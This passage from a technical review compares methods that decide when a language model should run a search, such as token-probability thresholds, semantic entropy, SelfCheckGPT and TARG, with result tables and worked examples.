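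Unlike Varshney and colleagues, who used the minimum, SCAAR combined the probabilities of a word's tokens with a geometric mean. A word with token probabilities of 0.7 and 1.0 scores 0.84 and passes a threshold of 0.8, although its first token alone would fail. In SCAAR's tests, average exact match was almost the same whether it scored words (40.0%) or single tokens (39.8%). Using the minimum may matter more for whole concepts, which tend to have more tokens.

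The team tested SCAAR on GPT-4o, a much stronger model than those in the earlier experiments, with 300 questions from each dataset. Searches per question are in brackets.

| Dataset | No retrieval | FLARE | SCAAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.5 | 55.6 (1.95) | 57.8 (1.88) |
| HotpotQA | 44.1 | 52.7 (2.43) | 55.5 (2.40) |
| IIRC | 29.7 | 40.0 (3.69) | 41.8 (1.83) |
| StrategyQA | 84.9 | 89.4 (2.57) | 89.8 (2.58) |

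SCAAR's lead over FLARE was at most three points, or about nine questions. The table gives each method's best result over several settings, which makes all of them look better than they would with a threshold fixed in advance. SCAAR's clearest advantage was on IIRC, where it needed half as many searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, FLARE improved GPT-4o by about 1 point, compared with 22.8 points for text-davinci-003. The two experiments differ in several details, but a model that already knows more of the answers has less to gain from searching.

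The extra language model also takes time. With Llama-3.1-8B, SCAAR needed 60 minutes for 300 questions, compared with 40 for DRAGIN.

The same experiments reversed the ranking of the older systems. With Llama-3.1-8B, FLARE beat DRAGIN on three of the four datasets, scoring 50.0 to DRAGIN's 36.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On that dataset, DRAGIN searched only 0.77 times per question, compared with 2.65 times with Llama-2-13B. Lin, Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the newer model's higher token probabilities. A threshold that works for one model can therefore trigger far fewer searches with another on the same questions.

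SCAAR calls GPT-4o a black box because its internal workings are hidden, but the method still needs the model's token probabilities. For models that don't return these probabilities, like the commercial ones Sah and colleagues tested, a trigger can use only the text of the answers.

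## Searching when repeated answers disagree

Sampling agreement requires only the text of a model's answers. A trigger based on it works in four steps:

1. Have the model answer the question, and keep that answer.
2. Sample several more answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
3. Compare the answers by meaning, and compute a score for how widely they spread.
4. If the score is above a threshold, search and have the model answer again with the documents in its prompt.

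The method assumes that a model's answers vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact. A model that learned a person's birthplace in training should name the same town every time, but one that didn't has to pick a plausible town and may pick a different one in each sample.

### SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence with other samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied this idea to long texts. They had text-davinci-003 write 238 encyclopedia-style articles, mostly about people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in about 73% of them. The model then wrote each article 20 more times. In the most accurate of five versions of the method, a language model checks whether each rewrite, taken separately, supports a given sentence. The sentence's score is the share of rewrites that do not support it, so a sentence stating a birthplace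 that is missing from 14 of the 20 rewrites scores 0.7.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent. The last column covers a harder task, finding seriously wrong sentences in articles that the model had not entirely made up.

| Score | All wrong sentences | Serious errors, partly sound articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
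| Lowest token probability | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 rewrites | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Same check against the real Wikipedia opening | 93.6 | 65.3 |

Sampling beat the model's own token probabilities on both tasks. When the probabilities came from a different model, LLaMA-30B, the lowest token probability scored 74.0 on the easier task, barely above chance. In the bottom row, the same check used the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the rewrites. This made almost no difference on the easier task but added 12 points on the harder one, probably because the rewrites repeated some of the original errors.

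### Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings

SelfCheckGPT tests one text against the samples, while semantic entropy measures how much the samples differ from one another in meaning. Semantic entropy suits short answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it more widely.

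The program first sorts the sampled answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the 2024 experiments, judges whether one answer implies the other. The program then computes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

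Here $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. The standard version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers shared a meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Wording has no effect, so ten differently worded answers in the same three groups would still have an entropy of 0.90, whereas an entropy computed over the exact strings would be 2.30.

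The score also depends on how the answers outside the largest group are divided. Groups of 6 and 4 answers give a score of 0.67, and groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.23, although the largest group has 60% of the answers in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five datasets, sampling ten answers per question. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True), which prompts the model to judge its own answer.

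The grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and reported high uncertainty. A trigger based on that result would have started a search for an answer the model had already given.

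### Choosing between no search, one search and several

*SUGAR* (Zubkova, Park and Lee, 2025) uses two thresholds on semantic entropy to decide how much to search. The system samples ten answers and computes their semantic entropy. Below the lower threshold, the model answers from memory. Between the thresholds, the system searches once. Above the upper threshold, it searches in several rounds, on the assumption that a very uncertain model needs more than one document to answer.

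Unlike the formula above, SUGAR's printed formula averages −ln *P* over the groups without weighting them by size, so a single differing answer has a large effect. If nine of ten answers agree and each group's probability is its share of the samples, the weighted formula gives 0.33 and SUGAR's gives 1.20. Thresholds for one formula therefore do not apply to the other.

The paper's main tables compare SUGAR on Llama-2-7B-chat with baselines on a different model, FLAN-T5-XL, so they can't isolate the effect of the trigger. A smaller experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat for every method. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the number of searches averaged over the two datasets.

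| When the system searches | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.50 | 18.25 | 0 |
| Always once | 58.50 | 22.75 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary entropy above its average | 65.00 | 34.25 | 1.04 |
| Ordinary entropy above SUGAR's threshold | 67.75 | 36.75 | 1.36 |
| Semantic entropy above its average (SUGAR) | 69.00 | 50.75 | 0.91 |

SUGAR was the most accurate of the three triggers and used the fewest searches. But choosing when to search can't fully explain its accuracy on SQuAD. A trigger that always picked the better of the no-search and one-search answers could reach at most 18.25 + 22.75 = 41%. SUGAR scored ten points higher, and those points must come from repeated searches or some other difference between the runs.

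The number of searches also doesn't reflect the time spent sampling answers. In the main experiment on TriviaQA, SUGAR searched 0.77 times per question but took 3.13 times as long as a system that always searched once, though part of the gap may be because the two systems used different models. On harder questions, a trigger may save few or no searches. In *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), a system triggered by semantic entropy searched between 0.93 and 1.00 times per question on three sets of questions that need several facts.

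*To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) tests disagreement between sampled responses as a trigger for searching during writing. The system drafts the next sentence as FLARE does, but it searches when the responses differ too much rather than when a token has low probability. The model writes a sub-question about the missing information, and the system searches for that. Dhole tested this with davinci-002, an older GPT-3 model, on questions from 2WikiMultihopQA.

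In a first trial with about 25 questions, two measures of disagreement appeared to beat constant searching. One was eccentricity, which treats the responses as points in a network of similarities and measures how far they lie from the centre. The other used the Jaccard index, the number of words two responses share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. On 75 questions the advantage disappeared. Constant searching reached an average F1 score (here, word overlap with the reference answer) of 0.581 with 4.6 searches per question. Eccentricity reached 0.561 with 2.2 searches, and the Jaccard index reached 0.524 with 1.9. The three eccentricity runs ranged from 0.525 to 0.594, so it is unclear whether halving the searches reduced accuracy.

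Counting the meaning groups worked badly, with an F1 of 0.411 in the small trial. A count ignores group sizes, so groups of 8, 1 and 1 look the same as groups of 4, 3 and 3. That may explain the poor result, but 23 questions are too few to be sure.

### Measuring agreement on each claim in a long answer

Agreement is harder to measure when an answer makes many claims. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may describe the person's family and the other their career, so the two differ without disagreeing about any fact. Resampling a single sentence has the same problem, because the new sentence may be about a different subject.

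Farquhar and colleagues test a generated biography one claim at a time. A language model splits the biography into factual claims and, for each claim, writes questions that the claim would answer. For "She was born in Leeds", one question might be "Where was she born?" The original model then answers each question three more times, without having to follow the biography's order of topics. The program computes semantic entropy over those three answers and the original claim, then averages the result across all the questions for that claim.

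The method was tested on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other online coverage. It ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). Because it scores each claim separately, a retrieval system can use it to choose which claims to look up, which a single score for the whole biography would not allow.

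### What the extra samples cost

Token probabilities come with the answer the model has already written, but semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten more answers and comparisons to group them by meaning. Each new answer is tested for entailment, in both directions, against one member of every existing group. This takes 18 tests if all ten answers have the same meaning and up to 90 if they all differ. SelfCheckGPT's most accurate variant needs 20 more versions of an article. It then compares each sentence of the original with each new version, which takes about 160 calls for an article of eight sentences.

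Using fewer samples reduces the computation. When Manakul and colleagues scored whole articles with 4 rewrites instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

Checking whether repeated answers agree can take longer than the search it might avoid. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples took 13.4 seconds per question, whereas a typical call to an outside source takes half a second or less. Unless searches are unusually slow or expensive, the reason to use this kind of trigger is to avoid misleading documents or to choose which claims to support with a citation.

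Recent tests also give reason to doubt that the extra samples improve detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on the same answers from newer models, with five samples for the methods that need them. The table gives average AUROC on question answering. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised product of token probabilities, so it requires only one answer.

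| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |

On question answering, perplexity beat both sampling methods on all four models. Semantic entropy scored much lower than the 0.790 it reached in 2024, but the newer test used half as many samples and included multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions, so the drop may not be due to the models. On mathematics, SelfCheckGPT beat perplexity on three of the four models but scored 0.611 on Qwen3-14B, where perplexity scored 0.776. Sampling is therefore not a safe default for a system that can read token probabilities.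 Systems that can't read them could use SelfCheckGPT, which outperformed verbalized confidence on question answering with three of the four models.

The probe in the last row is a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during a single answer. Zhang and Pei cite a correlation of 0.82 with the sampled score and a delay of less than a millisecond per token. The probe outperformed the sampled score it was trained to predict on three of the four models. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and Li, Fang and colleagues trained it on questions from the same datasets as the test questions.

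### When every sample repeats the same error

Random sampling can vary the answer drawn from a model without changing what the model learned. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95. There is about a 60% chance that ten samples will all give that answer, in which case the semantic entropy will be 0. Drawing a hundred samples would give a more precise estimate of the 0.95 but wouldn't reveal that the answer is wrong.

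Lowering the threshold for searching can't single out wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and 12 of those 30 are the same in every sample. Those 12 get the lowest possible disagreement score, as do correct answers that the model repeats every time. A threshold low enough to catch the 12 would make the system search for every question.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They acknowledge that it does not cover errors a model learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) observed models repeating wrong answers across samples and concluded that self-consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be true. Because every sample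 starts from the same prompt, a manipulative prompt can also push all the samples toward the same error. Agreement can mislead on specialist medical questions too.

The problem may grow as models improve. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) suggest that a weak model guesses more or less at random, while a stronger one makes an informed guess and repeats it. They proposed this to explain their results with groups of models, but did not test it separately.

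### Rephrasing the question or changing the language

SAC3-Q, one part of SAC3, tries to catch repeated errors by asking the model several paraphrases of a question and checking whether the answers still agree. This can expose an answer that depended on a particular phrasing, but the same model still supplies every answer. The full method also compares these answers with those from a second model.

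*Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowen, a system that adds more variation. Rowen writes six paraphrases of the question, then has the model answer them in English and in Chinese. A second model, Qwen-Max, also answers them. Rowen compares the answers across languages and across models, combines the two agreement scores, and runs a web search if the total is too low. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to compare Rowen with other triggers for the same kind of search. TruthfulQA is a fitting test because it covers common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA scores below come from a language model trained to judge truthfulness.

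| Trigger | TruthfulQA score | Share searched | StrategyQA accuracy | Share searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, from Llama-2-7B | 52.2 | 59.0% | 72.0 | 26.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, three versions combined | 53.1 | 51.3% | 69.5 | 30.0% |
| Paraphrases in one model (SAC3-Q) | 51.0 | 24.5% | 65.5 | 24.0% |
| Rowen | 59.3 | 23.0% | 75.6 | 20.0% |

Paraphrasing alone gave the lowest scores in the table on both datasets, though it triggered searches less often than the other single-model triggers on TruthfulQA. Rowen did better with about the same number of searches. Comparing languages alone scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, and comparing models alone scored 56.3, so either comparison seems to help more than paraphrasing. But the full version of SAC3 scored only 52.2, so adding a second model does not guarantee a large gain.

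But Rowen's detector was unreliable on misconceptions. After Ding and colleagues tuned its settings, it correctly detected whether an answer needed fixing in only 59% of TruthfulQA cases, compared with 73% on StrategyQA. A disagreement between languages also doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the model is less accurate in Chinese, a wrong Chinese answer can trigger a needless search when the English answer is correct.

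### Pooling answers from different models

Models with different training data may have learned different errors. If one model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0. If five of the ten samples instead come from a second model that always gives the right answer, the entropy rises to 0.69 and can trigger a search. If the second model learned the same error, the entropy stays at 0.

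Till and colleagues measured how much pooling helps, using teams drawn from 15 open models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. They tested on 11 tasks, including TruthfulQA, and drew about 40 answers per question in total, whether from one model or several. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, pooling raised AUROC by an average of 1.8% over the team's best single model and 5.6% over its median one. With gains of that size, a team would score about 0.815 if its best model had an AUROC of 0.80, or about 0.845 if its median model did.

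The gains are small but consistent, with 92% of these teams beating their best member and all of them beating the median. The median is the more realistic comparison when a designer doesn't know which model suits the questions. Pooling can also cost less than sampling one strong model 40 times, since some answers can come from cheaper models. All the answers were multiple-choice options or mathematical results, which a program can compare exactly, so these tests provide little evidence about open-ended answers that must be grouped by meaning.

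### Asking about one fact at a time

A model may get a detail wrong in a long sentence but right when asked about it alone. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model writing that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. Their system, ConFactCheck, picks out names, numbers and similar details and writes a question about each. When asked separately for the years Argentina won, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022. ConFactCheck flags the dates as doubtful because the two answers differ, and it doesn't need another sample of the full answer.

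When the answers match, ConFactCheck also checks the token probabilities of the new answer. If the five most likely tokens have similar probabilities, it still treats the fact as doubtful. The table compares ConFactCheck with sampling and paraphrasing on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, and the times are for Natural Questions.

| Method | Model calls or samples | Seconds | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | WebQA |
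|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | 20 | 13.4 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrases (SAC3-Q) | 5 | 15.5 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ConFactCheck | 3.8 | 9.5 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

ConFactCheck came close to SelfCheckGPT on two datasets and beat it on the third, with far fewer calls. With Qwen2.5-7B, it matched or beat SelfCheckGPT on all three. Paraphrasing again did poorly. Part of ConFactCheck's performance came from a step that uses token probabilities. Without that step, its Natural Questions score with Llama fell from 0.73 to 0.66. A system with access only to text would have to skip the step or pass the text to an open model for checking.

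Asking separate questions does not remove errors the model learned in training either. In the self-questioning test by Varshney and colleagues, the model missed more than half of its own errors. ConFactCheck can use a different model to answer its questions, so the check also benefits from a second set of training data.

Some of ConFactCheck's apparent mistakes would be useful in a system that adds citations. When asked which office building was once known as the State, War, and Navy Building, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but dated its construction to 1952 instead of 1871–1888. The test counted the whole answer as correct, so ConFactCheck lost marks for flagging it, even though the construction date needed a search.

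## Deciding once, before answering, whether to search

The simplest kind of trigger makes one decision per question. The model attempts an answer without documents, and the system computes a confidence signal from the attempt and searches if confidence is too low. This takes less work than checking every sentence, as FLARE does. An even simpler alternative is to skip the check and search once for every question.

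### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* compares 35 methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, using BM25 to search Wikipedia. Eight are complete retrieval systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and Rowen. The other 27 are uncertainty estimates, such as the average entropy of an answer's tokens or the similarity of several sampled answers. For each estimate, the researchers trained several simple classifiers to decide from the score whether to search, and reported the best one's results.

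Three of the complete systems differ from those described so far. IRCoT searches after each step of the model's reasoning, using the latest step as the query. Adaptive-RAG uses a separately trained classifier to determine from the question whether to run no search, one search or several. SeaKR measures uncertainty from the model's internal states.

The table averages results over three datasets whose questions need one fact (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA) and three whose questions need several (2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with 500 questions from each. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer. The last three columns are averages over all six datasets. AUROC measures how well a method's score separates the questions the model could answer unaided from those it couldn't.

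| Method | Accuracy, one fact | Accuracy, several facts | Searches | Model calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9 | 23.7 | 0 | 1.0 | |
| Always search once | 47.3 | 29.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | |
| Mean token entropy | 48.7 | 29.6 | 0.84 | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 49.2 | 29.5 | 0.78 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0 | 33.6 | 1.85 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| SeaKR | 44.3 | 31.3 | 1.60 | 13.1 | 0.61 |
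| FLARE | 44.5 | 29.5 | 2.59 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1 | 34.0 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 0.52 |
| IRCoT | 45.1 | 34.3 | 3.34 | 3.4 | |
| Rowen | 44.9 | 30.0 | 7.72 | 60.8 | 0.45 |
| Perfect choice of no search or one | 56.8 | 37.5 | 0.67 | 1.7 | |

On one-fact questions, the two simple estimates scored slightly higher than always searching and higher than every complete system. The differences are small given the standard error of about two points on each dataset. But computing all the uncertainty estimates together took less than an hour on an A100 GPU, compared with about 6 hours for SeaKR, 18 for DRAGIN and FLARE, and 36 for IRCoT. The count of model calls seems to leave out the extra sampled answers, which would make the sampling method look more efficient than it is.

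Simple confidence estimates do well on one-fact questions because the question usually contains all the words a search engine needs. Further searches add little, and each can bring in a misleading passage. IRCoT made 2.7 searches per one-fact question and scored 2.2 points lower than searching once. That leaves the system to decide whether the model already knows the answer, and a score computed over the whole answer the model gives without searching predicts this fairly well. DRAGIN's score predicted it barely better than chance, though its designers built it to react to single tokens, not to rate whole questions.

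On questions that need several facts, the simple estimates triggered a search 97% of the time, so they had almost the same accuracy as always searching once but needed nearly twice as many model calls. IRCoT, DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG scored four to five points higher by searching more than once. On 2WikiMultihopQA, mean entropy reached 37.8% and DRAGIN 45.6%, although the paper describes the simple estimates as comparable on these datasets.

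A perfect choice of when to search, shown in the last row, would search on 58% of one-fact questions, about the same share as the similarity method (59%). It would score 7.6 points higher because the similarity method often searched on the wrong questions.

The researchers also tested 1,659 factual questions from users of a commercial system built by the company MTS AI. Annotators rated the usefulness of each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average was 0.442 without searching, 0.736 with a search every time and 0.743 with a perfect choice of when to search. A trigger could therefore reduce the number of searches but barely improve the answers compared with always searching. Using mean entropy as the trigger led to searches for 42% of the questions and an average score of 0.601. Searching for a random 42% would have scored about 0.566, so mean entropy was somewhat informative, but using it lost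 almost half of the benefit of always searching.

### TARG decides from a short draft

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, reduced the unaided attempt to a short draft. Their system, TARG (training-free adaptive retrieval gating), works in three steps:

1. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without documents.
2. The system computes an uncertainty score from the draft.
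3. If the score is above a threshold, the system fetches five passages and the model answers with them. Otherwise it answers without them.

Wang and colleagues compared three scores:

- **Mean entropy** is the average entropy over the 20 positions.
- **The top-two gap** compares the two most likely tokens at each position. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores to probabilities. If the two highest logits differ by $g$, the uncertainty at that position is $e^{-g/3}$, and TARG averages this over the draft. A gap of 0 gives 1. A gap of 3, which makes the top token about 20 times as likely as the next, gives 0.37.
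- **Variation across drafts** uses five randomly sampled drafts. At each position, it is the share of drafts that don't have the most common token. If three drafts have "Paris", one has "Lyon" and one has "Nice", the variation is 0.4.

The variation score compares tokens position by position, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as disagreement. Unlike semantic entropy, it does not group answers by meaning.

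The table gives exact match, with the share of questions searched in brackets. PopQA asks about less well-known people and things.

| Model and questions | Never search | Always search | Entropy | Top-two gap | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 (2.8%) | 62.2 (33.8%) | 61.8 (0.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 22.4 (12.4%) | 23.0 (12.4%) | 22.8 (18.2%) |
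| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 38.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 (4.6%) | 39.6 (30.4%) | 38.6 (1.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 74.4 (52.4%) | 83.8 (0.1%) | 83.6 (0.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 (76.0%) | 36.6 (10.8%) | 36.4 (8.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 53.8 | 48.6 | 55.4 (13.2%) | 57.6 (0.8%) | 56.8 (2.6%) |

Always searching lowered accuracy in all six rows, by up to 13 points, so any method that rarely searched was bound to compare well with it. With Llama on TriviaQA, the gap score triggered a search for 0.1% of questions, which can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points over never searching, yet accuracy rose by 3.0. On Natural Questions, it triggered a search for 0.8% of questions, and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The runs must have differed in some way other than searching. In another test on Natural Questions, TARG searched for about 15% of questions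 and Llama again scored 57.6, so the additional searches brought no net gain.

Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the check as the model wrote its answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions and a threshold of 0.3, this raised the share of questions that triggered a search from 6.2% to 88.2% and the time per question from 4.1 to 20.6 seconds. Exact match barely changed, from 39.0 to 38.8, so one decision was enough, at least for short answers.

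### Whether entropy still works on newer models

The top-two gap and the variation score transferred better than entropy when Wang and colleagues switched from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B. Entropy triggered far more searches on TriviaQA and PopQA, and accuracy fell well below that of never searching. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, which leads a model to put most of its probability on one token. Entropy values then cluster together, so a threshold separates them less well.

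A higher threshold would have triggered fewer searches, so those two results partly reflect the choice of threshold. A plot of unaided accuracy against each score is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on any threshold. Llama's accuracy fell steadily as the gap and variation scores rose, but the trend for entropy was weaker.

Other studies don't show this weakness in entropy. In the 35-method comparison, which also used Llama-3.1-8B, mean entropy had the highest average AUROC of the five estimates examined most closely. Dong and colleagues used the newer Qwen3 models and found that entropy was slightly better than length-normalised probability at predicting whether a passage would help or harm an answer, in all seven of their main settings. The results may differ because nearly every token in a short answer is part of the fact, while the first 20 tokens of a longer answer can be mostly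 wording. The gap is a reasonable default for short drafts, but the evidence doesn't justify dropping entropy in general.

### Does the signal find the questions that a search would help?

Low confidence is useful as a trigger only if searching improves the answers it selects. Wang and colleagues checked this by answering each question both with and without documents. With Llama on TriviaQA, the gap score marked as uncertain 2.6% of questions that a search would fix and 15.2% that a search would break. Across two models and three datasets, the uncertain group contained more questions that a search would break than fix in five of six cases. (The paper gives the threshold as the one in its main tests, but it must have been lower, since a trigger that searches for 0.1% of questions can't mark 17.8% as uncertain.)

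These results contradict an assumption in the paper's argument for TARG. Wang and colleagues show that a trigger does at least as well as never searching if searches help on average when the score is above the threshold. At this threshold, searches did harm on average in five of the six cases. The score located most of Llama's fixable answers, missing only 0.6% of TriviaQA questions that a search would have fixed. But an uncertain answer can still be right, and a poor passage can easily lead the model to change it.

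Sah and colleagues' system asks the model for an answer and a stated confidence, then searches if the confidence is below a threshold. To test how well this chooses which questions to search for, they compared it with a control that made the same number of searches for randomly chosen questions. The table shows averages over 9,000 cases, from three commercial models each answering 3,000 questions. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

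| When the system searches | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| At random, matched in number | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Below the confidence threshold | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Perfect choice of no search or one | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

The confidence trigger beat the random control in 17 of the 18 model-dataset combinations, by 0.024 on average. This fits the modest AUROC of 0.628 for predicting whether retrieval helps.

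Some of that advantage may not come from choosing which questions to search for. The control reused answers from the never-search and always-search runs, while the confidence system used a different prompt and called the model twice. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the OpenAI model's confidence triggered a search for all 500 questions, so selection could not have helped, but the system still scored 0.015 above the control. Across all six datasets, this model searched for 98.5% of questions and scored 0.016 above always searching. Different prompts or random variation could therefore account for a good part of the 0.024 advantage. Only three of the 18 differences between the confidence system and always searching were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and one of those favoured always searching.

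Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same stored answers for the trigger and the control. They allowed an average of half a passage per question, so in most cases the system could search for at most half of the questions. Choosing by confidence beat the best policy that ignored confidence in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. This is the clearest evidence here that confidence helps to choose which questions to search for.

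Confidence was much less useful for deciding how many passages to read than for deciding whether to read any. When adding one passage changed whether an answer was right, low confidence distinguished the answers it corrected from those it made wrong with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.74. When going from one passage to five, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.58, close to chance. SUGAR's use of semantic entropy to choose how much to search therefore needs separate evidence, though SUGAR adds rounds of searching and not just passages.

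### How much a perfect trigger could gain

The possible gain in accuracy depends on how often searching fixes and breaks answers. A perfect trigger would keep every answer that a search fixes and avoid every search that breaks one. It would beat never searching by the share of answers fixed, and always searching by the share broken. Its lead over the better of those two policies is therefore the smaller share:

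$$\text{maximum gain} = \min(\text{share fixed},\ \text{share broken}).$$

Dong and colleagues measured how often searching fixed a wrong answer and how often it broke a right one, using Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with five passages. With the small pools of documents supplied with each question, searching fixed 33.7% of answers and broke 3.7%, so even a perfect trigger could beat always searching by only 3.7 points. With Wikipedia, searching fixed 14.7% and broke 13.2%, so a perfect trigger could gain 13.2 points. The real trigger gained 5.1 points with Wikipedia when limited to an average of two passages per question. With the pools it gained 1.1 points, and reading two or three passages for every question did better.

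A similar comparison appears in the work of Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*. Their condition for searching is

$$P_{\text{ret}} \times P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}},$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance of finding the right passages, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the chance of answering correctly from them, and $P_{\text{param}}$ is the chance of answering correctly unaided. If the search succeeds 70% of the time and the model then answers correctly 80% of the time, searching is worthwhile when the unaided chance is below 56%. The condition leaves out the cost of searching and assumes that the wrong passages always lead to a wrong answer.

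Chen and colleagues' system searches when the length-normalised probability of the model's unaided answer is too low. It also makes a second query from a passage the model writes, then keeps the documents closest to both queries. On five datasets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.8% exact match with ordinary retrieval and 37.9% with the full system, which searched for 92% of questions. Nearly all of the gain came from the second query, since removing it lowered the score to 36.0%, while removing the trigger left the score almost unchanged at 37.8%.

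The trigger helped a larger model more on questions it could often answer. Qwen2.5-72B scored 64.6% on TriviaQA when it searched on every question and 67.2% when a stricter trigger limited searches to 54% of questions. Asking the model directly whether it needed to search worked less well. The 7B model requested a search for only 0.1% of questions, even though searching would have raised its average score by 13 points.

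### When checking costs less than searching

Checking confidence can use more tokens than it saves by avoiding searches. Compared with always searching, Sah and colleagues' system fetched 20.4% fewer passages but used 28.2% more tokens, because every question needed an extra model call to produce the confidence score.

Checking confidence first saves time only if the share of searches skipped exceeds the check's time divided by the time to search and answer. Dong and colleagues measured answer times on an H100 GPU and used them to estimate the average time for each setting. The two middle columns below show the percentage of searches the system must skip to be faster than always reading one or five passages. The final column compares the trigger with the best policy that ignores confidence and takes the same average time, with a limit of two passages per question.

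| Questions, model and documents | Check (ms) | One passage (ms) | Five passages (ms) | Skips needed, one passage | Skips needed, five passages | Accuracy difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 107 | 146 | 276 | 73% | 39% | −3.0 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pools | 141 | 166 | 259 | 85% | 55% | −3.3 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 107 | 132 | 201 | 81% | 53% | +4.4 |
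| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 141 | 166 | 240 | 85% | 59% | −2.7 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 394 | 502 | 795 | 79% | 50% | +1.0 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 645 | 671 | 1,037 | 96% | 62% | +3.2 |

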